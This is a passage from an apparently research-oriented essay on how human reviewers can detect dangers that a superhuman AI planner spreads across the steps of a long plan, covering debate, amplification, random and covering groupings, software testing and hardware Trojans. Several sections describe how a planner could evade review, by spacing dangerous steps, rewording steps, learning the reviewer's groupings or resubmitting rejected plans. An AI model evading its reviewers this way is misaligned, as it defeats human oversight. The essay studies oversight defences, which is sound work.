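The obvious objection is that many correct arguments are fragile. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes wrote that the stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including every proof that needs all its steps to be correct. She admired the technical work, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original problem was how to distinguish honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones, and the new protocol excludes both.

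Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the requirement for cases that rest on human judgment. They argue that if each sub-claim is a rough judgment, people should be deeply suspicious of a conclusion that needs many of them to be exactly right. The proposer also needs only one stable argument, however many unstable ones there are. They hope that fragile arguments are mostly mathematical, in which case debaters could write those as formal proofs for a computer to check and use debate for the rest.

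In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving also suggested making arguments sturdier by gathering enough independent evidence for each simple claim and letting the majority decide. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have won more often if they had done this. But the evidence has to be independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say it is unclear whether a human judge could tell if it is. For example, ten safety papers that agree would look like a large majority even if they all relied on the same doubtful assumption.

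Claims about the safety of plans fit badly into the proposed division of labour. As with a proof, one overlooked combination can make such a claim false. But the claim also depends on human judgment about what a crane or a drug will do, so a computer can't check it as it checks a proof. Taken literally, the paper's reply would have reviewers reject most complicated plans, good or bad. That is safe, but a company that needs the plans will be under pressure to raise the limit.

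The rule would be less of a burden on plans with slack. Suppose the factory by the river claims that each of its ten discharges is 5% of the daily limit, for a total of 50%, but each false claim conceals a discharge of 15%. Five false claims would bring the total to exactly 100%, so it takes six to break the limit. That makes ρ 10/6, and if the factory did break the limit, checking one claim at random would expose it at least six times in ten. A planner facing the veto would have a reason to propose plans like this one, which stay safe despite several mistakes, over plans that are safe only if every detail is right. It would also have a reason to overstate the slack, so the reviewer would have to check that too.

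## Letting the reviewer choose the units

In a debate, the planner still proposes every division, and the opponent can only contest it. A reviewer could instead decide which steps to judge together. She could ask her own questions about the plan, divide every plan by a fixed rule, or rejoin and redraw the units the planner submitted. A fixed rule requires no insight into the plan, but asking good questions and redrawing units require some idea of what might go wrong.

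### Starting from a question

In iterated amplification, the person starts with a question and divides it herself, and she can use the answer to one subquestion to choose the next. Christiano and colleagues give an example close to plan review, in which someone has a hundred-page design document and wants to know the largest risks of carrying it out. They hope she could find out without reading it all, by splitting the question until each piece depends on a single fact in the document.

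This would work well on the hospital's plan. If the reviewer asks whether intensive care is ever without power, she needs only the dates of the three outages, which show that they overlap for an hour on day 11. The planner put the outages in separate units, but that doesn't matter because she never used those units. She would need only the same dates even if the plan had 1,000 steps.

But the result depends on her first question. If she asked only whether the work would finish on time, what it would cost and whether the new equipment met the regulations, she could get three true and reassuring answers. When Christiano and colleagues compare two transit designs, they include an open-ended request to look for problems in each design. Such a request would help a reviewer who hadn't thought to ask about power. But the system that answers it decides which problems she hears about, and if that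 system is a copy of the planner, she gains little independence from the planner.

A subquestion can also be useful enough for training but not for review. Christiano and colleagues point out that in training, the answers to subquestions only have to help a little, because the system can learn from any answer slightly better than its own. But a reviewer who becomes only slightly better at spotting dangers may still approve the hospital's plan.

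The reviewer may not keep control over how the plan is divided, either. To save her time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate her choice of subquestions, and this model does most of the dividing. They add that a very sophisticated system might eventually choose the subquestions itself. CeSIA describes a similar progression, in which people oversee the division at first and AI systems take over after learning from them. If the planner were one of those systems, it would again be dividing its own plan.

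In the experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran, a short program took the person's place, so, as they acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks. The tasks were five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The program split this problem into two questions, which point came first on the route and how far that point was from the destination, then added one to the second answer. The system learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program.

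### Cutting by length

With a fixed rule, nobody has to think of the right question. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used a rule to cut books, mostly novels, into about 200 passages each. The rule was designed to make passages similar in length and to favour cuts at blank lines and chapter ends. A version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

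Human judges compared each summary only with the text the model had just summarised, which at the higher levels was itself a set of summaries. The judges could also read summaries of what came before, so the checks were not entirely local. Dividing the work saved a great deal of time, because reading a whole book took a judge more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

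In the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any separate stage, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next, so someone who saw only the ratings of the pieces would have overestimated the quality of the whole.

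Wu and colleagues found that changing only where a book was cut could also produce significantly different summaries from the same model. They used this to produce several summaries of each book, but didn't investigate which cuts worked best. A rule for dividing a text can therefore affect the result even if nobody designed it to favour anyone.

Some of the model's errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues thought that a system that learned where to divide the text might avoid some such errors. They were less hopeful that it would catch a love or resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor to appear in any chapter's summary. The discharges into the river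 pose the same problem, because no unit contains enough to alarm its reviewer.

Wu and colleagues wanted to let the judges consult the original text when a summary was confusing, but one obstacle was that their models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Within a few years, developers had built models that could read a whole novel at once. Models therefore no longer need the text divided into sections, but the people who judge their summaries still do, because reading a novel takes them as long as before.

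A fixed rule prevents the planner from choosing where to divide the plan, but the divisions then don't depend on what the steps do. The hospital used such a rule when it gave each of its four reviewers three consecutive steps, and they missed the danger.

### Sorting the hospital's steps again

A reviewer can also ignore the planner's units and sort the steps herself. The table shows where the three outages (steps 3, 7 and 11) would go under four plausible groupings. This assumes the hospital's mechanical department looks after the generator, which is a diesel engine, and its electrical department looks after the batteries and grid supply.

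| Grouping | Generator away (step 3) | Batteries disconnected (step 7) | Grid off (step 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By week | Week 1 | Week 1 | Week 2 |
| By department | Mechanical | Electrical | Electrical |
| By piece of equipment | Generator | Batteries | Main switch |
| By effect on power to intensive care | Power | Power | Power |

Only the last grouping puts all three outages in one unit. Grouping by department would also do this if the hospital happened to have a single engineering department.

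Grouping by resource, which saved the food in Ana and Ben's freezer, is less reliable than it looked. An engineer might reasonably count the generator, the batteries and the main switch as three resources and give each its own unit. To group them together, the reviewer has to think of power itself as the resource, which means she must already suspect that the danger is a loss of power. Anyone who works in a hospital could guess that, but it is much less clear that a reviewer could guess the right category for a superhuman plan, which may be dangerous in ways nobody has seen before.

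She can use more than one category. If she draws up 20 headings and checks each of 1,000 steps against each heading, at one minute per check, she will need 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. Checking every pair of steps would take her four years. Sorting by heading can also expose interactions among any number of steps, since a unit labelled "power" would contain all the outages, whether there were two or three. A long list of headings is therefore a precaution that takes fairly little time, provided that each resulting unit is small enough for her to judge.

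The sorting has to be accurate, however. If she puts each step in the right unit 95% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she will sort three interacting steps all correctly 86% of the time, and seven only 70% of the time.

### Grouping by what the reviewer values

The reviewer may not have to guess the right category, because she can group steps by what she wants to protect. She knows what that is even if she doesn't understand the planner's methods. In a hospital, it might be patients, money, and access to buildings and records. She could put every step that affects patients in one unit without working out why the plan includes it. The three outages would go under "patients". A temporary password to part of the network and a later transfer of patient records to that part would both go under "access". She could use the same headings for every plan, and the planner has no obvious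 advantage over her in knowing what she cares about.

This way, the reviewer doesn't have to understand the planner's reasons, but she still has to trace the effects of each step. She can put a step under "patients" only if she can see that it affects them.

The reviewer can therefore miss a danger that works through an unfamiliar mechanism. In October 2018, dozens of phones and watches stopped working at a hospital near Chicago while engineers were installing an MRI scanner. Helium used to cool the scanner's magnet had leaked and disabled tiny timing components in the devices. Few people had known that helium could do this. Suppose a plan has nurses receive patients' alarms on such phones, and later has engineers vent the helium from a scanner. A reviewer sorting the steps in 2017 would have put the phones under "patients". She would probably have treated the helium as routine maintenance,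 since small amounts don't harm anyone.

Like the two drugs in 1988, this is a danger that no division would have exposed.

Grouping by value can also fail when the danger is easy to recognise. Suppose one step replaces the numbers on the hospital's doors with letters, and another introduces a system that sends the emergency team to a patient by door number. Anyone who reads both steps will see the problem. But a reviewer who sorts the steps one at a time would probably put the door signs under "visitors" or "decoration". She can't tell that the signs affect patients until she has read about the emergency system, and the sorting was supposed to bring those two steps together.

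A reviewer of a hospital's plan could group every step that might affect patients into one unit, but that is almost every step, so she would be back to judging most of the plan at once. She could ask the planner to label which steps might affect patients, but then she would have to trust its labels. A separate AI system could label them instead, though it would need to understand the plan nearly as well as the planner does.

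For ordinary plans, grouping by value is probably still better than grouping by date or department, because most of the ways a plan can hurt patients or lose money are well known. It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain if the planner knew many more ways of getting things done than the reviewer does.

### Evidence from checking software

Software engineers have tested whether dividing a system helps the programs and people who look for faults in it. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a program checks each part of a system separately, relying on assumptions about how the other parts behave. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, examined every way of dividing each of a set of systems into two parts, using two verification programs. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of the repeated tasks, to find out whether checking the parts separately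 would still work on systems too large to check whole.

It worked on larger systems in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh and colleagues called the results discouraging. Because the study covered every division, it shows that even an ideal choice of two parts would rarely have helped much on these systems. It doesn't measure how well people choose divisions.

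Trying every division is also impractical for long plans. A 12-step plan can be split into two units in 2,047 ways, but for a 1,000-step plan the number has 301 digits.

Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) reported better results in *Learning to divide and conquer*. In their case studies, divided checking handled larger systems significantly better than undivided checking did. Cobleigh worked on this study too. The choice of examples may explain some of the difference, since researchers tend to pick case studies that suit their method. A decade earlier, in *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) had found that success depended critically on building suitable "abstraction modules", simplified stand-ins for parts of the system. To build a good stand-in, a reviewer presumably has to understand the part it replaces fairly well, which may not be possible with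 a superhuman plan.

All three studies concern the effort of checking. With assume-guarantee reasoning, a bad boundary can make the check too slow to finish, but it doesn't cause the program to approve a faulty system. A bad boundary in a plan can waste the reviewer's time and also hide a danger from her.

Some evidence also comes from human reviewers. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase and colleagues (2019) asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review about 100 lines of changes to a small computer game. One change gave an enemy character new behaviour, and the other tidied up code that all the enemies shared. Half the participants received the two changes mixed together, and half received them separately. The experimenters had planted three faults, so each group of 14 had 42 chances in total to find one.

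| | Changes together | Changes separate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the division had no effect. Only the p-value for false alarms is below the usual threshold of 0.05. That result rests on seven false alarms in total, and the experimenters tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so it could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, it would matter for plans, because a reviewer who raises fewer false alarms will reject fewer safe plans.

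Dividing the changes did not help the participants find faults. According to di Biase and colleagues, students in an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim (2015) did better with divided changes and took about the same time.

The experiment gives little evidence about whether reviewers choose divisions well, because the experimenters made the division, along an obvious line between two different jobs. They also didn't test whether separating the changes hides faults that arise only when the two are combined. The participants could consult the rest of the game's code whenever they liked, which the reviewer of a single unit may not be able to do.

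### Tax law and the other party's boundaries

American tax law has well-developed rules for ignoring boundaries that somebody else has drawn. Under the *step-transaction doctrine*, a court can treat several formally separate steps as one transaction and tax them accordingly. Taxpayers choose how to arrange their affairs and often know the rules well, so the tax authority is in much the same position as a reviewer whose planner has divided its own plan. Courts use three tests:

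- **Binding commitment.** Was someone legally bound to take the later steps when the first one took place?
- **Interdependence.** Would the earlier steps have been pointless without the later ones?
- **End result.** Did the taxpayer intend all the steps from the start as parts of one plan to reach a particular result?

Suppose gifts of up to $20,000 to any one person are tax-free, and a mother wants to give her son $60,000. She gives $20,000 to him and $20,000 to each of two neighbours, who pass the money on to him the next day. If the neighbours signed nothing, the binding-commitment test treats the gifts as separate. The interdependence test treats them as one, because her only reason for giving the neighbours money was to get it to her son. The end-result test also treats them as one if the tax authority can show what she intended.

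If one neighbour had looked after her for years, she might well have wanted to thank him. Her gift to him would then make sense by itself, so the interdependence test would no longer connect it to her son. A court would have to rely on evidence of her intentions.

The binding-commitment test is the strictest. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), the Supreme Court refused to treat two distributions of a company's shares, in 1961 and 1963, as a single distribution because the parent company had no commitment to make the second when it made the first.

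The tests can give different results on the same facts. In the 1970s, McDonald's acquired a group of restaurants and paid the owners in its own shares, which they sold within the year. If the acquisition and the sale were separate steps, the acquisition was a tax-free reorganisation. If they were one transaction, McDonald's had in effect bought the restaurants outright and could claim larger deductions. Unusually, the company wanted the steps joined. The owners had no legal duty to sell their shares, so the steps failed the binding-commitment test. But in 1982 a federal appeals court joined them under the other two tests, because the owners had wanted cash all along and would not have agreed to the deal without a way to sell.

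In 1987 the US Tax Court considered the case of other restaurant owners who had also sold their McDonald's shares within a year of receiving them. This time the court treated the steps as separate, because it believed the owners had originally meant to keep the shares. The steps in the two cases were nearly the same, and the main difference was what the courts believed the owners had intended.

Nobody designed these tests for dangerous plans, and they don't do well on the hospital's.

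| Test | Would it join the three outages? |
|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Only if the hospital had already committed itself to the other two outages when it sent the generator away |
| Interdependence | No, because overhauling the generator is worthwhile even if nobody replaces the batteries or the switch |
| End result | Yes, but it would join the other nine steps as well, since all twelve serve to renew the equipment |

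The interdependence test misses the danger, though it sounds the most suitable. It checks whether the steps need each other to achieve their purpose, but the outages are connected only by an effect that nobody wanted. The end-result test gives the reviewer the undivided plan, which was already too large for her to judge.

Grouping steps by purpose works better in tax law because the taxpayer was usually trying to save tax or get money to a particular person. It could also work against a planner that deliberately splits up a harmful project, if the reviewer can find out what the project is for. Courts can use letters and testimony to establish what someone intended, but a reviewer may have much less evidence of what an AI system intended. In an accident like the hospital's, there is no harmful intention to find.

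Courts use the doctrine to combine or disregard steps, but they generally don't invent steps that never took place, so it doesn't help with a plan whose danger is hidden inside one broad step. Courts also usually apply the tests afterwards, when everyone knows which steps took place and the government can still collect the tax, whereas the hospital's reviewer has to decide before the generator leaves.

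### Planning around the reviewer

Taxpayers can plan around each of these tests. They can leave the later steps out of any contract if they are worried about the binding-commitment test, and find a separate reason for every step if they are worried about interdependence. Waiting longer between steps makes a single intention harder to prove. These precautions carry some risk, since a neighbour who has promised nothing may keep the $20,000.

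A planner may be able to avoid a reviewer's rule more easily. If the reviewer judges consecutive steps together, the planner can space out the dangerous ones, and if she sorts the steps under headings, it may only have to change the wording. "Turn off the grid supply for an hour" plainly belongs under "power", but "fit the new main switch" might not be sorted there, even though the workers would do the same thing.

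Having three overlapping tests gives courts some protection, because taxpayers can't be sure which one a court will apply. But it also sometimes leaves honest taxpayers unsure what they owe. A reviewer could likewise keep her headings secret and change them from time to time. But each time she rejects a plan, she reveals something about how she grouped its steps. A planner trained on thousands of her verdicts might learn to predict her groupings, even if she never wrote them down.

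## Choosing the units at random

If the reviewer draws lots to decide which steps go together, and does so only after the planner has submitted the plan, the planner can't deliberately put the dangerous steps in different units. Even a planner that has learned the reviewer's habits from her verdicts can't predict the draw. The reviewer also doesn't have to guess what kind of danger to look for. However, any single draw will probably miss the danger.

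### Random boundaries and random groups

With *random boundaries*, the steps stay in their original order and a random draw determines where each unit ends. With *random groups*, the reviewer shuffles the steps before dividing them into units, so steps from opposite ends of the plan can end up in the same unit.

Random boundaries wouldn't have helped the hospital much, because the outages were on steps 3, 7 and 11, and no six consecutive steps include all three. If a single boundary were chosen at random from the 11 gaps between steps, three of those gaps would keep the outages together, but one reviewer would then have to judge ten or eleven of the twelve steps. A group of six steps drawn at random, however, is as likely to contain steps 3, 7 and 11 as any other three.

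Suppose reviewers divide a 1,000-step plan into runs of 50 and choose the position of the first boundary at random. Two steps that are ten places apart fall in the same unit 80% of the time, while steps 50 or more places apart never do. Seven interacting steps that all lie within that ten-place stretch also share a unit at least 80% of the time, because only the distance between the first and last matters. If reviewers instead assign steps to random groups of 50, any two steps have a 4.9% chance of sharing a unit, however far apart they are, and the chance that all the interacting steps share one falls quickly as their number grows. A planner could therefore defeat random boundaries by spacing out the dangerous steps, but it would have to increase the number of steps that interact to defeat random groups.

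### The chance that the dangerous steps meet

Suppose reviewers deal *n* steps into equal groups of *b*, and a danger needs *k* particular steps. The first of these lands in some group. That group has *b* − 1 places left, out of *n* − 1 in the whole plan, so the second step joins it with probability (*b* − 1)/(*n* − 1). If it does, *b* − 2 places out of *n* − 2 remain for the third step, and so on. The chance that all *k* steps share a group is therefore

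> (*b* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × (*b* − 2)/(*n* − 2) × … × (*b* − *k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* + 1).

For the hospital's three outages, this gives 2/11 × 1/10 = 1/55 with groups of three, and 5/11 × 4/10 = 2/11 with groups of six.

Reviewers can improve these odds by repeating the random division. If one division exposes the danger with probability *p*, then *N* independent divisions all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. To have a 95% chance of catching the outages, reviewers would need 164 divisions into groups of three, or 15 into groups of six. The 164 divisions would require 656 reviews, but the plan contains only 220 triples, so reviewers would do better to check each triple once. The 15 divisions would require 30 reviews of six steps each.

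A plan of 12 steps doesn't need random selection, because one person can read all of it. The numbers below are for a plan of 1,000 steps in groups of 50.

| Order of the interaction | Chance that one division exposes it | Divisions for a 95% chance | Units to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 60 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.24% | 1,269 | 25,380 |
| 4 | 0.011% | about 27,000 | about 540,000 |

A reviewer who spends an hour on each unit would need about 30 working weeks to have a good chance of catching a given pair of steps, and more than 12 years for a given triple. With 20 units, each extra step that the danger requires makes all the steps about 20 times less likely to land in the same unit. Units of 100 steps would make this four times as likely for a triple, but the reviewer would have twice as much to take in at once.

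Some programs that search for the best settings of systems with many variables also use random groups. They improve one group of variables at a time and then reshuffle, so that interacting variables have a chance of being adjusted together. *Cooperative coevolutionary Modified Differential Evolution with Distance-based Selection for Large-Scale Optimization Problems* (2022) gives the example of 1,000 variables in 10 groups. After 60 shuffles, the chance that two given variables have shared a group is 99.82%. By the formula above, it would be 44% for three variables and under 6% for four. *Surrogate Model Assisted Cooperative Coevolution for Large Scale Optimization* (2018) credits Omidvar and colleagues with pointing out this steep decline and suggesting more frequent shuffles. A program can reshuffle with very little computation, but human reviewers have to read the whole plan again each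 time. Even for programs, *A Fast Differential Grouping Algorithm for Large Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2019) considers random division a poor way to find a good grouping, because it doesn't try to detect which variables interact.

The formula is too pessimistic when many different sets of steps are dangerous. Suppose a 20-step plan includes the factory's ten discharges into the river, and any seven of them together break the daily limit. If reviewers randomly divide the steps into two groups of ten, the chance that a particular set of seven discharges lands in one group is only 0.3%, but the chance that one of the groups contains at least seven discharges is 18%.

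### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The reviewer has to recognise the danger once its steps are in front of her. If she would spot the three outages only half the time, the number of divisions into groups of six needed for a 95% chance of catching them rises from 15 to 32. The figure of 32 holds only if her misses are independent. If she misses a danger because she doesn't know how the steps interact, she will miss it after every shuffle.

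The planner also has to commit to a plan before the draw, and letting it resubmit would weaken that commitment. A plan with the fatal triple survives 15 divisions only about 5% of the time, but if the planner could make a trivial change after each rejection and ask for new draws, it would get the plan through within 20 attempts about 64% of the time. So the hospital would have to count each rejection against later versions of the same plan.

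Scattered steps must still make sense to the reviewer. Most of the hospital's steps would, because they name a piece of equipment and have a date. But a step such as "repeat the previous change at the other sites" would be unclear without the step before it.

Shuffling can also cause false alarms by separating the outages from a step that makes them harmless, such as an early return of the generator. Repeated reviews make false alarms more likely. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 1% of units has a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 reviews, and is almost certain to raise one in 1,200. Someone with access to the rest of the plan would therefore have to investigate each alarm before rejecting anything.

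Chemists have a simpler version of this problem. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) describes mixing several chemicals in a test tube to find out which ones react. A reaction shows only if the tube contains every chemical in a reacting set. Researchers have studied how to find such sets in as few experiments as possible since a 1999 paper by Torney, according to *Non-adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs with Queries* (2025), and some of them allow for a fraction of the results being wrong. But in these models, adding a chemical never stops a reaction, whereas adding a step to a plan can remove a danger.

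### Covering every combination

Reviewers can also do without a lottery and choose the units so that every pair of steps, or every triple, appears together in at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a collection a *covering*. The hospital could get one for pairs by combining its four original units two at a time:

| Division | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | C and D |
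| 2 | A and C | B and D |
| 3 | A and D | B and C |

Any two of the twelve steps appear together in at least one of these six units. Gordon and Stinson's *Coverings* gives the general result that three divisions into halves are enough to put every pair of steps together whenever each half has an even number of steps. But reviewers would still miss the hospital's danger, because the outages are in A, C and D, and each reviewer sees at most two of the original units.

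The *Schönheim bound* gives a minimum for the number of units. To cover every pair of steps, step 1 must appear with each of the 11 others. A unit of six includes only five others, so step 1 must appear in at least three units. The same is true of all twelve steps, which makes at least 36 appearances and requires at least 6 units. To cover every triple, the units that contain step 1 must cover every pair of the other 11 steps, with five of those steps in each unit. By the same reasoning, this takes at least 7 units, so the whole plan needs at least 12 × 7 / 6 = 14.

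The next table compares this minimum with the smallest coverings that Gordon and Stinson list for 12 steps in units of six. For order 6, the only covering consists of all 924 possible units. The last column gives the number of units reviewers would have to judge if they used random divisions instead.

| Order of the interaction | Schönheim bound | Smallest known covering | Random units for a 95% chance |
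|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 36 | 41 | 96 |
| 5 | 132 | 132 | 394 |
| 6 | 924 | 924 | 2,766 |

Fifteen is the fewest units that can cover every triple, since *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) reports that the known covering is optimal. With these units, one reviewer is certain to see the three outages together. Random groups take twice as many reviews to reach a 95% chance of this. The units also don't need to be kept secret, because a planner that knows them all in advance still can't stop any three steps from appearing together in at least one unit.

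A planner that knew the hospital was covering only pairs could spread three outages over three of the original units, as they were here. The hospital can make this harder by shuffling the steps before it forms units A to D. The three divisions would still cover every pair, and they would catch a given triple 51% of the time, compared with 45% for three independent random divisions.

Coverings become very large for long plans. If a plan has 1,000 steps and each unit holds 50, covering every pair of steps takes at least 420 units, and 780 are enough, because reviewers can divide the steps into 40 bundles of 25 and make a unit from each pair of bundles. Covering every triple takes at least 8,580 units, which would be more than four years of full-time work for one reviewer at an hour per unit. Covering every group of four takes at least 186,760 units.

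Somebody also has to find the covering. Gordon and colleagues built many of their coverings by repeatedly choosing the unit that contained the most combinations not yet covered. But their program kept a list of all possible units, and no computer could list every way to choose 50 steps from 1,000. *Covering Designs*, an online collection with more than a hundred contributors, only includes coverings of up to 99 elements, with units of up to 25. For triples in a 1,000-step plan, a general result by Erdős and Spencer guarantees only that a covering with about 92,000 units or fewer exists. Reviewers can draw random groups for a plan of any length without such a search.

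### How many conditions real failures need

Both methods are practical for interactions of order 2 and infeasible for high orders, so their value depends on which orders occur. Software testers have useful data on a similar question, namely how many conditions had to hold at once when a program failed.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA scientific data system. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, reports that 67% of those failures needed only one condition to trigger them. Testing every combination of two conditions would have caught 93% of the failures, and testing every combination of three would have caught 98%.

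Kuhn and colleagues also compared earlier studies. Of 109 medical device recalls with detailed enough records, only three involved more than two conditions, and none involved more than four. No failure in an early version of the Mozilla browser or the Apache web server needed more than six conditions.

If dangers in plans followed the NASA pattern, reviewing random groups of steps would catch most of them. Suppose reviewers judged 60 random divisions of a 1,000-step plan into groups of 50, and recognised every danger they saw. They would find all the dangers that lie in a single step, 95% of those that need two steps and 13% of those that need three, or about 92% of all dangers.

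Plans may not follow this pattern. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". The 2004 paper warns that testing combinations may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and a plan is a sequence of events. It also cites a study of the Remote Agent, a program that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of two kinds of error in the planning software, but only about half of the errors in two other components. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, still puts the maximum at about six conditions and adds that testing can't be guaranteed to find every defect.

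### Faults that somebody chose

The software data cover accidental faults. A programmer has no reason to make a mistake that takes six conditions to trigger, but a planner seeking approval may have a reason to create a danger like that, and it can redesign its plan to do so. If it raises the order of a danger from 2 to 4, the chance that those 60 divisions expose the danger falls from 95% to less than 1%.

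Tests of computer chips provide some evidence about deliberate faults. A *hardware Trojan* is a hidden circuit that does harm only when it receives a particular signal. *MERO*, a paper on detecting these circuits, explains that conventional tests often miss them because engineers designed those tests to find manufacturing defects.

Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, put Trojans into the design of an encryption circuit. Each Trojan monitored eight of the 128 bits of the key and activated only when those bits matched a chosen pattern. The experimenters then ran sets of test keys. The smallest set, with 11 keys, included every pattern on every pair of bits, while the largest, with 17,544, included every pattern on every group of eight. In one experiment they kept the eight positions fixed and tried eight different patterns.

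| Every pattern covered on groups of | Test keys | Trojans triggered, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 11 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 37 | 1 |
| 4 bits | 112 | 5 |
| 5 bits | 252 | 5 |
| 6 bits | 720 | 8 |
| 8 bits | 17,544 | 8 |

Tests that would catch most accidental software faults therefore caught few or none of these Trojans. Random test keys triggered Trojans about as often as the same number of systematic keys, but they missed some bit patterns. For example, 11 random keys missed about 5% of the patterns on pairs of bits.

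These testers had two advantages over a reviewer of plans. Every test key sets all 128 bits, so each test tries one pattern on every group of eight bits, while a unit of a plan shows the reviewer only some of the plan's steps. The testers could also have a computer run all 17,544 tests, while a person reviewing that many units would get tired.

Voyiatzis and colleagues assume that attackers keep their triggers small, because a larger trigger needs more circuitry and is easier to notice. Planners face a similar constraint, since a danger that depends on many steps is less reliable, but it is hard to say how much this would limit a superhuman planner.

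### Why spot checks are enough for some proofs

Random spot checks are far more powerful for a special kind of proof, called a *probabilistically checkable proof*. If one line of an ordinary million-line proof is invalid, checking a single random line has a one in a million chance of finding it. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several other computer scientists proved that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. She always accepts a correct proof, and if the claim is false, she rejects it with a probability of at least one half, whatever the author has written. Ten independent checks let a false claim through less than once in 1,000 times.

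The rewriting spreads any error over most of the text. To record the numbers 3 and 5, for example, an author could take the straight line with height 3 at position 0 and height 5 at position 1, and list its height at every position from 0 to 100. If he changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes steeper and 100 of the 101 heights change, so one random entry will almost certainly reveal the difference. If he alters only a few entries, most of the others still lie on the original line, and a checker can test whether randomly chosen entries lie on one line. The real constructions use more complicated curves and further checks, but they rely on the same effect.

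The danger in a plan can be confined to a few steps. Nine of the hospital's twelve steps would look the same in a safe plan. No known encoding of plans would spread the danger so that a reviewer could see it in almost any small set of steps. Encoding the plan's text as heights on a curve would be easy, but a person who read three of those heights wouldn't recognise a power cut.

The method works for proofs because formal rules determine whether a line is valid. If somebody wrote equally exact rules for what makes a plan safe, a planner could prove that its plan obeyed them and encode that proof for spot checks. The proof would cover only the dangers included in the rules, as with a proof by Hoare's rule. Debate handles concentrated errors differently, by rejecting arguments in which a randomly chosen sub-claim would be too unlikely to reveal the error.

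### Making the planner choose at random

Reviewers could instead try to make the planner's own choices random. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, consider tasks with many equally good answers, such as writing code or advising researchers on which experiments to run. A dishonest AI system could choose high-scoring answers that also serve a hidden purpose. A planner has the same freedom when it divides its plan or chooses among plans that would serve the user equally well. Pfau and Irving limit their proposal to cases where no single bad answer is catastrophic, so applying it to the hospital goes beyond what they claim.

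They propose training the system, called Alice, in a game against another system, called Bob.

1. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer without seeing the test.
3. If the test doesn't label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can give an answer that scores about as well and passes his test.

Bob's test needn't have anything to do with real evil. Suppose there are three equally good plans. If Alice always proposes the first, Bob can choose a test that only the second passes and win every time. His best strategy is to pick one of the three at random and label the other two evil. Alice's best strategy is also to choose at random, which wins her a third of the games. In general, if both players have unlimited computing power, Alice ends up equally likely to choose any of the high-scoring answers, so she can't favour those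 that serve a hidden purpose.

Choosing evenly among those answers is safe only if enough of them are good. Pfau and Irving therefore make a *symmetric solutions assumption*, that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score. For example, a flawed program may have a similar version without the flaw. They conclude that at least half of Alice's answers will be good.

The guarantee of one half holds if each bad answer has a good neighbour that no other bad answer shares, which is a slightly stronger assumption than the one Pfau and Irving state. There are 462 ways to divide the hospital's steps into two groups of six, and only 84 of them put the three outages together. Each of the other 378 separates one outage from the other two, and swapping that outage with a harmless step in the other group would produce a good division. Every bad division is therefore close to a good one,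 but a division chosen uniformly at random is good only 18% of the time because many bad divisions share the same good neighbours. Pfau and Irving say that a finer analysis would have to define "near".

If the planner is choosing only how to divide a finished plan, the game would at best pick a division at random, which the reviewer could do herself. The game might be more useful when the planner is choosing the plan itself. The hospital's fatal plan is close to a safe one that replaces the batteries after the generator has returned. A one-half chance of getting the safe plan is terrible protection for a single hospital. But if a hidden purpose depended on the outcomes of ten separate plans, each with an independent one-half chance of being the outcome it required, it would succeed only about once in 1,000 times. Pfau and Irving are mainly concerned with purposes that a system pursues across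 many answers.

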